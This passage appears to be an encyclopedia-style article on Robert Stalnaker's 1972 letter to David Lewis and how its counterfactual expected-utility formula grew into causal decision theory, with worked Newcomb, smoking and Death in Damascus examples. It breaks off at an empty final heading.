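# Robert Stalnaker's 1972 letter to David Lewis and the origin of causal decision theory

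## The puzzle and the ideas behind the letter

On 21 May 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis, a fellow philosopher interested in the logic of "if", suggesting a new way to calculate the expected utility of an act. The usual calculation weights each result by its probability on the evidence that the agent does the act. Stalnaker proposed weighting it by the probability that it would come about if she did the act. Causal decision theory, the family of views on which an agent should weigh only what her act can influence, grew out of this suggestion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in print in 1978, and Lewis wrote in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that they were following "a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker".

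The published text, Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), is a two-page extract in Harper, Stalnaker and Pearce's *IFS* (1980), a collection of papers on conditionals. Citations give four different years for it. The letter itself is dated 1972. The book came out on 31 December 1980 but has a 1981 copyright date, and one library catalogue lists the book as Harper, Pearce and Stalnaker (1981), *IFS Conditionals, Belief, Decision, Chance and Time*. The fourth year, 1971, is a mistake in at least one online bibliography, which lists Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis, May 21, 1971*. Stalnaker does not seem to have counted the letter as an article, since MIT's list of his publications, *Robert Stalnaker* (2009), has no entry for it.

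### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists describe a choice by the acts open to the agent, the states the rest of the world may be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100 for him, the effort of studying reduces his utility by 10, and he puts his chance of passing at 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so he should study.

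Dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an act that is better in every state, is a safe guide only where the act does not influence the state. A lazier student might misapply it by reasoning that he will either pass or not. If he will, studying is wasted effort (90 against 100), and if he won't, it is wasted as well (−10 against 0), so he should stay in bed. The argument fails because studying affects whether he passes.

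The phrase "his chance of passing if he studies" leaves open what sort of probability is meant. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), took it to be the conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of the state S on the evidence that A is true. It equals P(A and S) divided by P(A). Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, connected this ratio to betting, since it sets the fair odds for a bet on S that is called off if A turns out false. By Jeffrey's rule, the expected utility of A is the sum, over all the states, of P(S | A) times the utility of doing A in S. The view that one should maximise this quantity is now called evidential decision theory. Part of its appeal is that it gives the right answer in the student's case without mentioning causes. Lewis rejected the rule but fairly summarised the thought behind it as "You make the news, so make the news you like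 best." On this view, an act is judged by how welcome it would be to learn that you are going to do it, and since you can bring that news about yourself, you should choose the act whose news would please you most.

One thing can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Robert Nozick showed in 1969 how sharply this can make Jeffrey's rule conflict with dominance. In his example, which he named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb, an agent who knows the full setup faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that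 she would take that box alone.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose, and let utility go by dollars. On the evidence that she takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.9. On the evidence that she takes both, it is 0.1. Jeffrey's rule then gives:

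- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So she should take one box, by a wide margin. But the columns of the table show that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. The forecast has already been made and she cannot change it, so the objection to the student's dominance argument does not apply here, and by dominance she should take both boxes.

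The clash arises even when the predictor is far less than 90% accurate. Lewis worked out the general condition for a choice in which an agent may take a small good that is also a sign of a great evil. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent should refuse the good whenever taking it raises the probability of the evil by more than the ratio of the good's value to the evil's harm. In Newcomb's problem the good is $1,000 and the evil is the loss of $1,000,000, so the ratio is one in a thousand, and the clash arises if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The clash can also arise without a predictor. Two prisoners who know that they think alike, and who must each decide in isolation whether to cooperate with the other, are in much the same position, because each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's but has no effect on it.

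The case is awkward for Jeffrey's rule because its conditional probabilities follow the same pattern as the exam's. Studying goes with passing (0.9 against 0.5), and taking one box goes with finding the million (0.9 against 0.1). The figures don't distinguish studying, which influences the result, from taking one box, which is only evidence of it. Some philosophers accept this and take the one box, chiefly because, they argue, people who do so come away richer. Defenders of dominance reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. The argument was still new in 1972, when Stalnaker told Lewis that he had "just discovered" the puzzle. He had, however, spent several years on a subject that turned out to bear on it.

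### Conditionals and nearest worlds

That subject was the meaning of conditionals such as "if he were to study, he would pass", which can be written A > S, where A is "he studies" and S is "he passes". In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Stalnaker gave an account of when such a sentence is true. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The nearest world where A holds is the one that differs least from the actual world. A > S is true if S holds in that world and false if S does not hold there. If he does in fact study, the nearest world is the actual one, so the conditional is true if he passes and false if he doesn't. If A is impossible, there is no such world, and every conditional that starts with A counts as true.

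On this account, if A is possible, there is exactly one nearest world where A is true. Since he either passes or fails in that world, exactly one of A > S and A > not-S is true. The assumption of a single nearest world is strong, because there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Later causal decision theorists had to decide whether to accept it.

Because A > S is an ordinary proposition, true in some worlds and false in others, it has a probability like any other. Which probability? In a note to the 1968 paper Stalnaker mentioned that Jeffrey and the philosopher Ernest Adams had discussed how conditionals relate to conditional probabilities, and said he hoped to present his own way of drawing the connection elsewhere. He did so in the 1970 paper, whose leading idea is that the two simply coincide:

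P(A > S) = P(S | A)

Stalnaker first treated probabilities as degrees of rational belief. The ratio that defines P(S | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero, but people still have opinions about what would have happened under conditions they know to be false. His example was that Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election if he had not been assassinated. Stalnaker therefore extended conditional probability to cover such cases. He then introduced the conditional as the proposition whose probability equals the conditional probability, and found that it obeys the logic he had already reached using possible worlds. Reaching the same logic by two independent routes must have looked like good evidence for the equation.

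Adams had observed that people are ready to assert "if A, then S" roughly to the degree that they think S probable given A. The equation also promised to explain this, since it made P(S | A) the probability that the conditional is true. Lewis was drawn to the idea too. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, discusses a passage from a textbook that Lewis began and abandoned, in which he identified the conditional's probability with P(S | A). In this version, the conditional presupposes A, and its "probability" is computed on the supposition that A holds. Schwarz thinks that this version survives Lewis's own later attack, because a quantity computed in that way does not obey the standard laws of probability. The philosopher Daniel Nolan thinks it fails like the other versions.

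### Lewis's triviality result

In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976), Lewis attacked the idea that the probability of a conditional equals the corresponding conditional probability, and he listed Jeffrey, Brian Ellis and Stalnaker among those who had linked the two. He proved that, outside trivial cases, no reading of the conditional makes them always equal, whether or not it uses nearest worlds.

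The student is enough to show how the proof runs. Suppose he thinks it an even chance that he will study. His overall probability of passing is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. By the ordinary laws of probability, his probability for the conditional splits into two parts:

P(A > S) = P(A > S | S) × P(S) + P(A > S | not-S) × P(not-S)

Now suppose the equation holds for him whatever he learns. If he learned that he will pass, his probability of passing given that he studies would be 1, so P(A > S | S) must be 1. If he learned that he will fail, it would be 0, so P(A > S | not-S) must be 0. Weighting these values by his probabilities of passing and failing makes P(A > S) equal to P(S), which is 0.7. But the equation makes it equal to P(S | A), which is 0.9. The two can agree only if studying is irrelevant to passing, and the same goes for any other pair of propositions. The "trivial cases"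 are belief states too simple for one proposition to bear on another in this way.

One might object that the equation need not hold after every sort of learning, since perhaps no one's total evidence could ever be a bare "I will fail". Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, granted this point but showed that the contradiction returns even if people learn only the members of some finite list of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. One might also object that sensible people perhaps never become completely certain of their evidence. Lewis derived a contradiction for that case too, using Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence. He left open the possibility that "if he studies, he passes" expresses a different proposition for each state of belief, in which case his arguments do not apply. But then two people with different beliefs may no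 longer be talking about the same thing when they disagree over a conditional.

For nearest-world conditionals, P(S | A) and P(A > S) can differ. Suppose the student gives probability 0.45 to studying and passing, 0.05 to studying and failing, 0.25 to passing without studying, and 0.25 to failing without studying. P(S | A) depends only on the worlds where he studies, and it is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. P(A > S) depends on all four kinds of world. The conditional is true where he studies and passes, false where he studies and fails, and can safely be counted true where he passes without studying. If studying would have saved him in all the worlds where he fails without studying, P(A > S) is 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.95. If it would have saved him in none of them, because (say) the students who study are the ones who would pass anyway, P(A > S) is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

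In both cases the probabilities sum to 1, since "If he studied, he would fail" gets the remaining 0.05 or 0.30. So supposing that he studies yields a probability distribution over what would happen, and this generally differs from the distribution he should adopt on learning that he will study. As long as the equation held, P(A > S) was the conditional probability, which is used in betting and learning, so nobody had to ask what P(A > S) was for. Without the equation, it has no obvious use. Stalnaker addresses this at the start of the extract. He notes that the probabilities of conditionals form a distribution, "excepting the absurd case" (an impossible A, for which A > S and A > not-S both get probability 1), and goes on: "What it is good for, I would like to suggest, is deliberation".

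The letter may be a reply to Lewis's proof, but the printed text does not establish this. The extract plainly starts in the middle of a discussion, and its first words, "It does seem to me worth noting", sound like an attempt to save something after conceding a point. However, the text never refers to the proof, which Lewis did not publish until 1976, and the volume contains no letter from Lewis. Stalnaker often put philosophical work into letters; Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Robert C. Stalnaker*, lists two more that were published in edited books, one to Harper and one to Brian Skyrms. The best evidence for the connection is the arrangement of the volume. Harper and colleagues placed the letter directly after Lewis's triviality paper, at the head of a new part called "Conditionals for Decision Making (Another Paradigm)". Stalnaker was one of the editors, so the order presumably reflects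 how he saw the matter by 1980, but it does not show what he was answering in May 1972.

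## What the letter proposes and how it argues

### Moving probability between worlds

Stalnaker opens by remarking that for a fixed A the probabilities P(A > S) form a distribution. This is easiest to understand if one thinks of supposing A as moving probability from world to world. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) repeats a three-world example of Lewis's, which can be illustrated with an umbrella. A woman gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds: one where she takes her umbrella and it rains, one where she takes it and it stays dry, and one where she leaves it at home and it stays dry. Supposing that she takes the umbrella moves the 1/3 from the no-umbrella world to the nearest world where she has it, which is the dry one, because carrying an umbrella does not cause rain.

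| World | Before | Conditional on taking it | Moved to the nearest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Umbrella, dry | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| No umbrella, dry | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Lewis called the operation in the last column *imaging* when he described it in print in 1976. He wrote that probability "is moved around, but not created or destroyed". Each world's whole share goes to exactly one world, so the shares still sum to 1 and the result is a probability distribution.

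Conditioning, the operation in the middle column, removes the no-umbrella world and scales up the other two in proportion. Both operations change as little as possible, but in different respects: conditioning preserves the ratios between the worlds where A is true, while imaging moves probability no further than it must. Taking the umbrella is some sign that she has noticed clouds, so conditioning raises the probability of rain from 1/3 to 1/2. Imaging leaves it at 1/3. Imaging also works when she is certain that she will leave the umbrella at home, when the conditional probability is undefined.

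### The formula and the ostrich

Stalnaker puts this second distribution to use in deliberation as follows. Let S₁ to Sₙ be a complete list of the possible outcomes of an act, no two of which can occur together. Then:

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

This is the act's counterfactual expected utility. It differs from Jeffrey's quantity only in using P(A > S) instead of P(S | A). Because only the S's have utilities, each S must specify everything the agent cares about, including the trouble of doing the act. Later writers often let S be a state instead, and use the utility of doing A in S.

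Stalnaker's argument for the change is that someone who is deliberating wants to compare what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another. A difference between P(S | A) and P(S) shows that she takes A to be evidence for S, but she may still think that A does nothing to produce S. If she does think so, and S is something good, Stalnaker writes that "only an ostrich" would see any reason for doing A, since she would be acting to change the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. A gardener who carried an umbrella in the hope of rain would be making this mistake. Lewis later made the same complaint about evidential decision theory, saying that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

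This argument is rather thin. A convinced evidentialist wants the good outcome, not evidence for its own sake, and observes that people who act in a certain way tend to get it. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023), evidentialists accept that the agent cannot bring about a different state but deny that causality matters to practical rationality, so calling them ostriches won't persuade them. The passage does identify the point at issue, which is whether a correlation can give an agent a reason to act when she knows that her act is not responsible for it. It does not show that conditionals are the best way to leave such correlations out.

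### Both boxes, and a bet against the million

Stalnaker then turns to Newcomb's problem. His reaction is that "there is only one rational choice", the dominating act of taking both boxes, assuming that nothing in the story causes an earlier event. His version of the expected-utility principle also recommends taking both boxes, so the conflict between expected utility and dominance disappears.

Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. The forecast does not depend on what she does, so the nearest world where she takes one box and the nearest world where she takes both contain the same forecast as the actual world. The probability that the million would be there is therefore q for either act:

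- one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever q is. If q is 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. If q is 0.1, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. The evidential calculation gave a higher value to taking one box because it used 0.9 for that act and 0.1 for taking both.

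The formula also works where dominance gives no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redescribes the problem with "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" as the states. Neither act then dominates, because taking one box is better if the forecast is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and taking both is better if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against nothing). If she took one box, the forecast would be right if and only if the million is there. If she took both, it would be wrong if and only if the million is there. The million is there with probability q in either case, so the two sums are the same as before.

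Stalnaker adds that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she has not won the million. This follows from his using the two kinds of probability for different purposes, with conditional probability kept for revising beliefs. Once she has chosen, the agent knows that she took both boxes, and if the predictor is right 90% of the time, her probability for the million should now be 0.1. Suppose that, before she opens the box, someone offers to sell her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the box is empty. She should buy it, since her expected gain is 0.9 × $100 − $50 = $40. If she had taken only one box, she should have refused it.

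Stalnaker thinks the bet gives her no reason to regret her choice, because "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". If the box is empty, taking it alone would have got her nothing instead of $1,000. She may well wish that the predictor had expected something else of her, but her choice came too late to affect the prediction.

### Mixed cases and the man who may smoke

In Newcomb's problem, the correlation between act and state is entirely non-causal. Stalnaker points out that his formula also covers mixed cases, where an act is correlated with an outcome partly because the act helps to cause the outcome and partly for some other reason. These two parts of the correlation can add up, work against each other or cancel out.

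In a made-up case, half of the patients with some illness have a severe form and half a mild form. Without medicine, 50% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones relapse, and the medicine lowers each figure by 12 percentage points. But 80% of the severe cases take it, against 20% of the mild ones. The medicine's benefit and the larger share of severe cases among those who take it cancel out, so the relapse rate is 34% both among those who take it and among those who don't. For a patient who cannot tell which form he has, taking the medicine is no evidence about relapse, and by Jeffrey's rule he should refuse it if it has any drawback. Stalnaker's formula uses the probability that he would relapse if he took it, 28%, and if he did not, 40%, so it counts the full 12-point benefit.

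An agent may also be unsure whether a correlation is causal. In the letter's example, a man deciding whether to smoke finds two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. One is a common cause, in which a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a genetic tendency to a nervous temperament that often inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking sometimes causes cancer. Jeffrey recalls in *Decision* that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take a common genetic cause seriously as late as 1959, so the example was less artificial in 1972 than it looks now.

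Stalnaker gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. On the common-cause hypothesis, suppose half of all people have the disposition. Of these, 90% smoke, and 40% get cancer whether or not they smoke. Of the rest, 10% smoke, and 10% get cancer, again whether or not they smoke. The cancer rate is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% among smokers and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% among non-smokers. On the direct-cause hypothesis, suppose half of all people smoke, and smoking raises the risk from 13% to 37%. Both hypotheses predict the same statistics, including that half of all people smoke, so the man's own smoking would not favour one over the other.

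| Probability of cancer | Common cause | Direct cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given that he smokes | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Given that he does not | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| If he were to smoke | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| If he were not to | 25% | 13% | 19% |

The 25% is the overall cancer rate if there is a common cause. On that hypothesis smoking would leave his genes, and therefore his risk, as they are. Now let cancer have a utility of −100 for him and smoking a utility of +18:

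- Jeffrey's rule: smoking −37 + 18 = −19, abstaining −13
- Stalnaker's formula: smoking −31 + 18 = −13, abstaining −19

He should abstain by Jeffrey's rule and smoke by Stalnaker's formula. The whole 24-point gap counts against smoking if he uses conditional probabilities. Only 12 points count against it if he uses the probabilities of the conditionals, because he thinks there is an even chance that smoking is responsible for the gap. The two rules therefore disagree only if the pleasure of smoking is worth between 12 and 24 units to him. If it is worth less than 12, he should abstain by either rule.

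### The tickle defence

In the example, Stalnaker stipulates that, if there is a common cause, the man has "no independent way" to find out whether he has the disposition, a condition that turned out to be important.

Suppose instead that he could find out whether he had the disposition, say from a craving felt by everyone who has it and no one else. Under the common-cause hypothesis, his risk would be 40% if he felt the craving and 10% if he did not. Smoking would not change either figure, because it would give him no further evidence about his genes. Provided that neither the craving nor his choice was evidence for one hypothesis over the other, the gap between his conditional probabilities would shrink to the 12 points that come from the direct-cause hypothesis. Jeffrey's rule would then give the same answer as Stalnaker's.

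In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells turned this thought into a general defence of evidential decision theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name: imagine that you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. With the tickle to go by, you would learn nothing further about the box from your own choice. Nobody has such a tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, or "metatickle", in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the reasoning in steps:

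1. If a common cause lies behind the act and the state, it can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires.
2. Let T be a full description of those beliefs and desires. Given T, the act is equally probable whether the common cause is present or absent.
3. Irrelevance of this kind runs both ways, so for an agent who knows T, the act is no evidence about the common cause. It is then no evidence about the state either: P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

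Once the correlation is gone, the dominating act also has the higher expected utility by Jeffrey's rule. Eells thus agreed with Stalnaker that one should take both boxes. He denied only that decision theory needs conditionals or causes to explain why.

Critics have challenged both the assumption of self-knowledge and the claim about how common causes work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock objected that some people do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them correctly too. Stalnaker's smoker could be one of them. Eells might reply that a sufficiently self-aware smoker would notice any disposition strong enough to make him smoke, but the smoker might notice only that he likes cigarettes and be unable to tell whether the gene caused him to like them.

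Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they lead to her choice. A common cause might then influence the choice by affecting which decision rule she follows. Khan notes that Eells discounted this possibility, arguing that the agent will think whatever made her rational, such as her training, has a far stronger influence than the common cause. That is believable for a smoking gene, but much less so for Newcomb's predictor, who might make forecasts by finding out how people reason about such choices.

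One can also stipulate that the correlation persists, much as the letter does. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows, including any first inclination towards one box, changes her probability that the prediction matches her choice, given that choice. Neal argues that such a set-up is feasible with present technology if the predictor need only be moderately accurate. In such a set-up, self-knowledge does not remove the correlation, and Jeffrey's rule still favours one box, though Neal thinks the agent should take both.

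Eells later recast the defence as a process in which the agent's leaning towards an act changes her view of the state, which in turn changes her leaning. According to Huttegger, Brian Skyrms showed that such deliberation does not reliably make the two theories agree, even on Eells's assumptions. Huttegger's own model does make them agree in Newcomb's problem, except when the agent expects to be less than fully effective in carrying out her choices. Khan found that the theories disagree again in problems where each act looks worse once the agent leans towards it, unless one adds further, questionable assumptions.

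Jeffrey more radically denied that the smoker has a decision to make. In his version of the example, a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis gives probability 0.3 to having the bad form of the gene. His probability of cancer is 0.093 if he continues and 0.025 if he quits, so quitting comes out ahead. But continuing would come out ahead whichever form he became certain he had. Jeffrey takes this to show that the man is not making up his mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up". On this view, quitting would be better news than continuing, but neither is an option for the smoker.

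The claim that Stalnaker's smoker has no choice is hard to accept, because his temperament only inclines him to smoke. In the illustrative figures, one in ten people with the disposition never start smoking. The philosopher James Joyce argued that a deliberating agent may see her decision as the cause of her act, however closely the act is correlated with other things. If the smoker does have a choice, it would be strange for him to prefer quitting when he knows that he would prefer to continue whether he learned that he had the gene or that he didn't.

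### The expectation of actual value

Someone who accepts all the letter's verdicts may still ask why an agent should maximise this particular sum. Andrew Bacon offered an answer in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his result shows that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, which is roughly the value of the outcome the act would in fact have. An agent seldom knows this value, but she can estimate it by averaging over the possibilities.

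Stalnaker's formula is this average. If exactly one of the conditionals A > S₁ to A > Sₙ is true, the actual value of A is the utility of the outcome in that conditional, and P(A > Sᵢ) is the probability that Sᵢ is that outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the actual value of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than the actual value of taking one, whatever the predictor forecast, so its expectation must also be $1,000 higher.

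A small example shows that Jeffrey's quantity cannot be an expectation of this kind. Suppose that the agent does A in world 1, where its value is 100, and in world 2, where its value is 0, but not in world 3. Let x be the actual value of A in world 3, meaning the value it would have had there. If she divides her probability equally between worlds 1 and 3, Jeffrey's rule gives A an expected utility of 100, because she does A only in world 1. The expected actual value is (100 + x)/2, which equals 100 only if x is 100. If she divides her probability equally between worlds 2 and 3 instead, Jeffrey's rule gives 0, and x must be 0. But x is a fact about world 3, so it can't vary with her beliefs.

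An evidentialist can reply that she never set out to estimate an act's actual value. Bacon takes the expectation of that value to be the basic guide to action, and his result counts against her only if she agrees. The result also assumes counterfactual determinacy, which holds that for each available act there is a fact about which outcome it would have. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, a declined bet on the toss has no actual value to estimate.

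## How the formula became causal decision theory

The letter became known through Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which developed the letter's formula into a general theory of choice. Gibbard and Harper had issued it as a working paper in January 1976, and the reprint in *Ifs* starts on the page after the letter.

In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Harper (2022) recalls how he and Gibbard came to write their paper. During a talk by Jeffrey at a conference in the spring of 1975, Harper brought up Lewis's triviality result and Stalnaker's response to it. That evening he told Gibbard, who was staying at his house, and their long discussion led to a draft. Harper also describes the letter as "responding to" Lewis's proof, and says that Lewis first presented the proof at a meeting in Montreal in 1972, where Stalnaker responded. Harper was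 writing fifty years later, but he was already discussing the exchange in 1975, so the letter probably was a reply to the proof.

Gibbard and Harper's bibliography lists two of Stalnaker's published papers on conditionals. Later writers trace the theory to the letter itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper "elaborated and made public" Stalnaker's solution to Newcomb's problem. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, lists Stalnaker first among the theory's "founding fathers" and attributes the same formula to him and to Gibbard and Harper.

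### Efficacy and news value

Starting, like the letter, from what would happen if the agent did each act, Gibbard and Harper define two quantities. Both use the desirability D(O) of each complete outcome O, and they differ only in the probabilities:

- V(A) = the sum over outcomes of P(O | A) × D(O)
- U(A) = the sum over outcomes of P(A > O) × D(O)

V is Jeffrey's quantity, which they interpret as the value of the act as news. U is Stalnaker's, which they interpret as the act's efficacy in getting the agent what she wants, and they argue that U is the genuine expected utility. They also proved a result, missing from the letter, about when the two agree. It requires only that each world is nearest to itself:

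1. In a world where A is true, the nearest world where A is true is that world itself. So A > S is true there if and only if S is.
2. "A and (A > S)" is therefore true in exactly the same worlds as "A and S", and has the same probability.
3. Dividing both probabilities by P(A) gives P(A > S | A) = P(S | A).

Suppose that A > S is probabilistically independent of A, so that the agent's probability for the conditional would not change if she learned whether she will do A. Then P(A > S | A) = P(A > S), and so P(A > S) = P(S | A). If this holds for every act and outcome, U and V are equal. The equation P(A > S) = P(S | A), which Lewis had refuted as a general law, is thus true in many ordinary cases.

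The student from the triviality example illustrates independence. In the worlds where he studies, "if he studied, he would pass" has a probability of 0.9. In the other worlds, he is as likely to pass as to fail. The conditional also has a probability of 0.9 there if studying would have saved him in four-fifths of the cases where he fails, since 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. In that case, his decision to study is no sign of whether studying works for him, and Jeffrey's rule and Stalnaker's assign studying the same value.

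In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if she took one box, she would find the million" is true if and only if the million is there. With the 90% predictor, its probability is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. So the conditional is probabilistically dependent on the act, although the act has no causal effect on the contents of the box. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, the probability of the conditional is 0.5. U is then $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, while V is $900,000 and $101,000.

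Gibbard and Harper also give an example without a predictor. King Solomon believes that sending for Bathsheba would be a sign that he lacks charisma, and that kings without charisma face revolts. He also believes that sending for her would not help cause a revolt. He gives "If I sent for her, there would be a revolt" the same probability as "There will be a revolt." But both would become more probable for him if he learned that he was going to send for her.

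### Death in Damascus

When an agent decides on an act, she learns that she will do it, so U can change as she makes up her mind. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead of taking one whatever she believes about the forecast. Gibbard and Harper found a case where the change does matter.

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. According to the note *Death in Damascus*, the story comes from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, and the freely available draft of the paper lacks the case. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and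 only if the book names the city where he will be.

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0. V is 0.1 for either city. U depends on how likely the man thinks he is to go to Aleppo:

| Probability that he goes | Probability that the book names Aleppo | U(go to Aleppo) | U(stay in Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
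| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Whether he expects to stay or go, he should do the opposite, because his choice of either city is evidence that the other would have been better.

Harper long held that a rational choice must be "ratifiable", meaning that deciding on it gives the agent no reason to prefer something else. Neither city passes this test, but tossing a fair coin does. Gibbard was less satisfied with the coin, because a man who has decided to toss it expects to do just as well by picking either city outright, and so has no particular reason to go through with the toss. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Brian Skyrms proves that if the man keeps adjusting his leanings gradually towards whichever act currently looks better, he ends up evenly balanced between the cities.

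In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed based an objection on this balance. Suppose that Death predicts perfectly but cannot foresee a coin toss, and that the man may pay a small fee to let a toss choose his city. If he picks a city himself he will certainly die, whereas the toss gives him an even chance of surviving. Yet once he is evenly balanced, U is 0.5 for each city and 0.5 less the fee for the toss, so to maximize U he must refuse to pay, however small the fee. Ahmed calls this "absurd advice". James Joyce replies that although the city the man picks is sure to be fatal, the other is sure to be safe, and until he picks he can't tell which is which. On Joyce's view, then, the man already estimates his chance of surviving in either city as even, and paying for the toss would not improve it.

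Harper found Joyce's arguments strong enough that he considered giving up ratifiability as a requirement, but he admits that he would still be unwilling to pick either city. His reluctance is easy to sympathise with, because only a man who refuses to buy the toss knows that he is about to die.

### Judging each act by later beliefs

If deciding changes the agent's beliefs, perhaps she should judge each act by the beliefs she would have after choosing it. Andy Egan argued for something like this in 2007. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and missing would be terrible. She thinks that her aim is good and that she probably won't shoot. But a brain lesion causes both murderous impulses and bad aim, so shooting would be evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. "If I shot, I would hit him" is very probable for her now, so by Stalnaker's formula she should shoot.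 Egan thinks she obviously should not. He takes the relevant probability to be the one the conditional would have once she had learned that she was shooting, P(A > S | A).

Fusco (2022), in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, points out that a causal theorist who uses the beliefs she would have after acting will follow evidential decision theory in every case, including Newcomb's problem. By Gibbard and Harper's result, P(A > S | A) equals P(S | A), so she is computing V. Egan accepts taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he cannot adopt the revised rule in general. His considered view is only that the original rule is wrong.

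Gibbard and Harper had noticed that an act's U becomes equal to its original V once the agent has decided on it. They did not think that this erased the difference between the two theories, because the U of the *other* acts does not become equal to their V. The figures for Newcomb's problem show why:

| | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
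| After deciding on both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Within each row, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The revised rule compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, so it evaluates each act using a different opinion about what is in the box.

This explains how the theories remain distinct, but Mary still has a problem, which Fusco illustrates by changing the weapon. Mary can now post the tyrant a bomb, and the lesion makes people get addresses wrong. A correctly addressed bomb is worth +1,000 to her and a wrongly addressed one −1,000. Before posting it, she is 90% confident that she would get the address right, so U(post it) is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800, against 0 for doing nothing. After posting it, she is only 25% confident that she got the address right, so the bomb in the post is worth 0.25 × 1,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = −500. If someone then offers to intercept it for $100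 (worth 100 to her), she should accept, which leaves her $100 worse off than if she had done nothing.

If Mary knows that the offer is coming and that she will accept it, she can treat posting the bomb as a sure loss of $100 and decline to post it. But even when no offer is coming, she can predict that she will regret posting it as soon as she has done so. Fusco answers that these later beliefs deserve no special trust, because Mary's act determines what evidence she will have but not whether she has the lesion. Fusco therefore doubts that an agent should always revise her beliefs in the usual way on learning what she has done. This is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with the letter, in which an agent who has taken both boxes is supposed to bet against the million precisely because she took them.

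### The untossed coin

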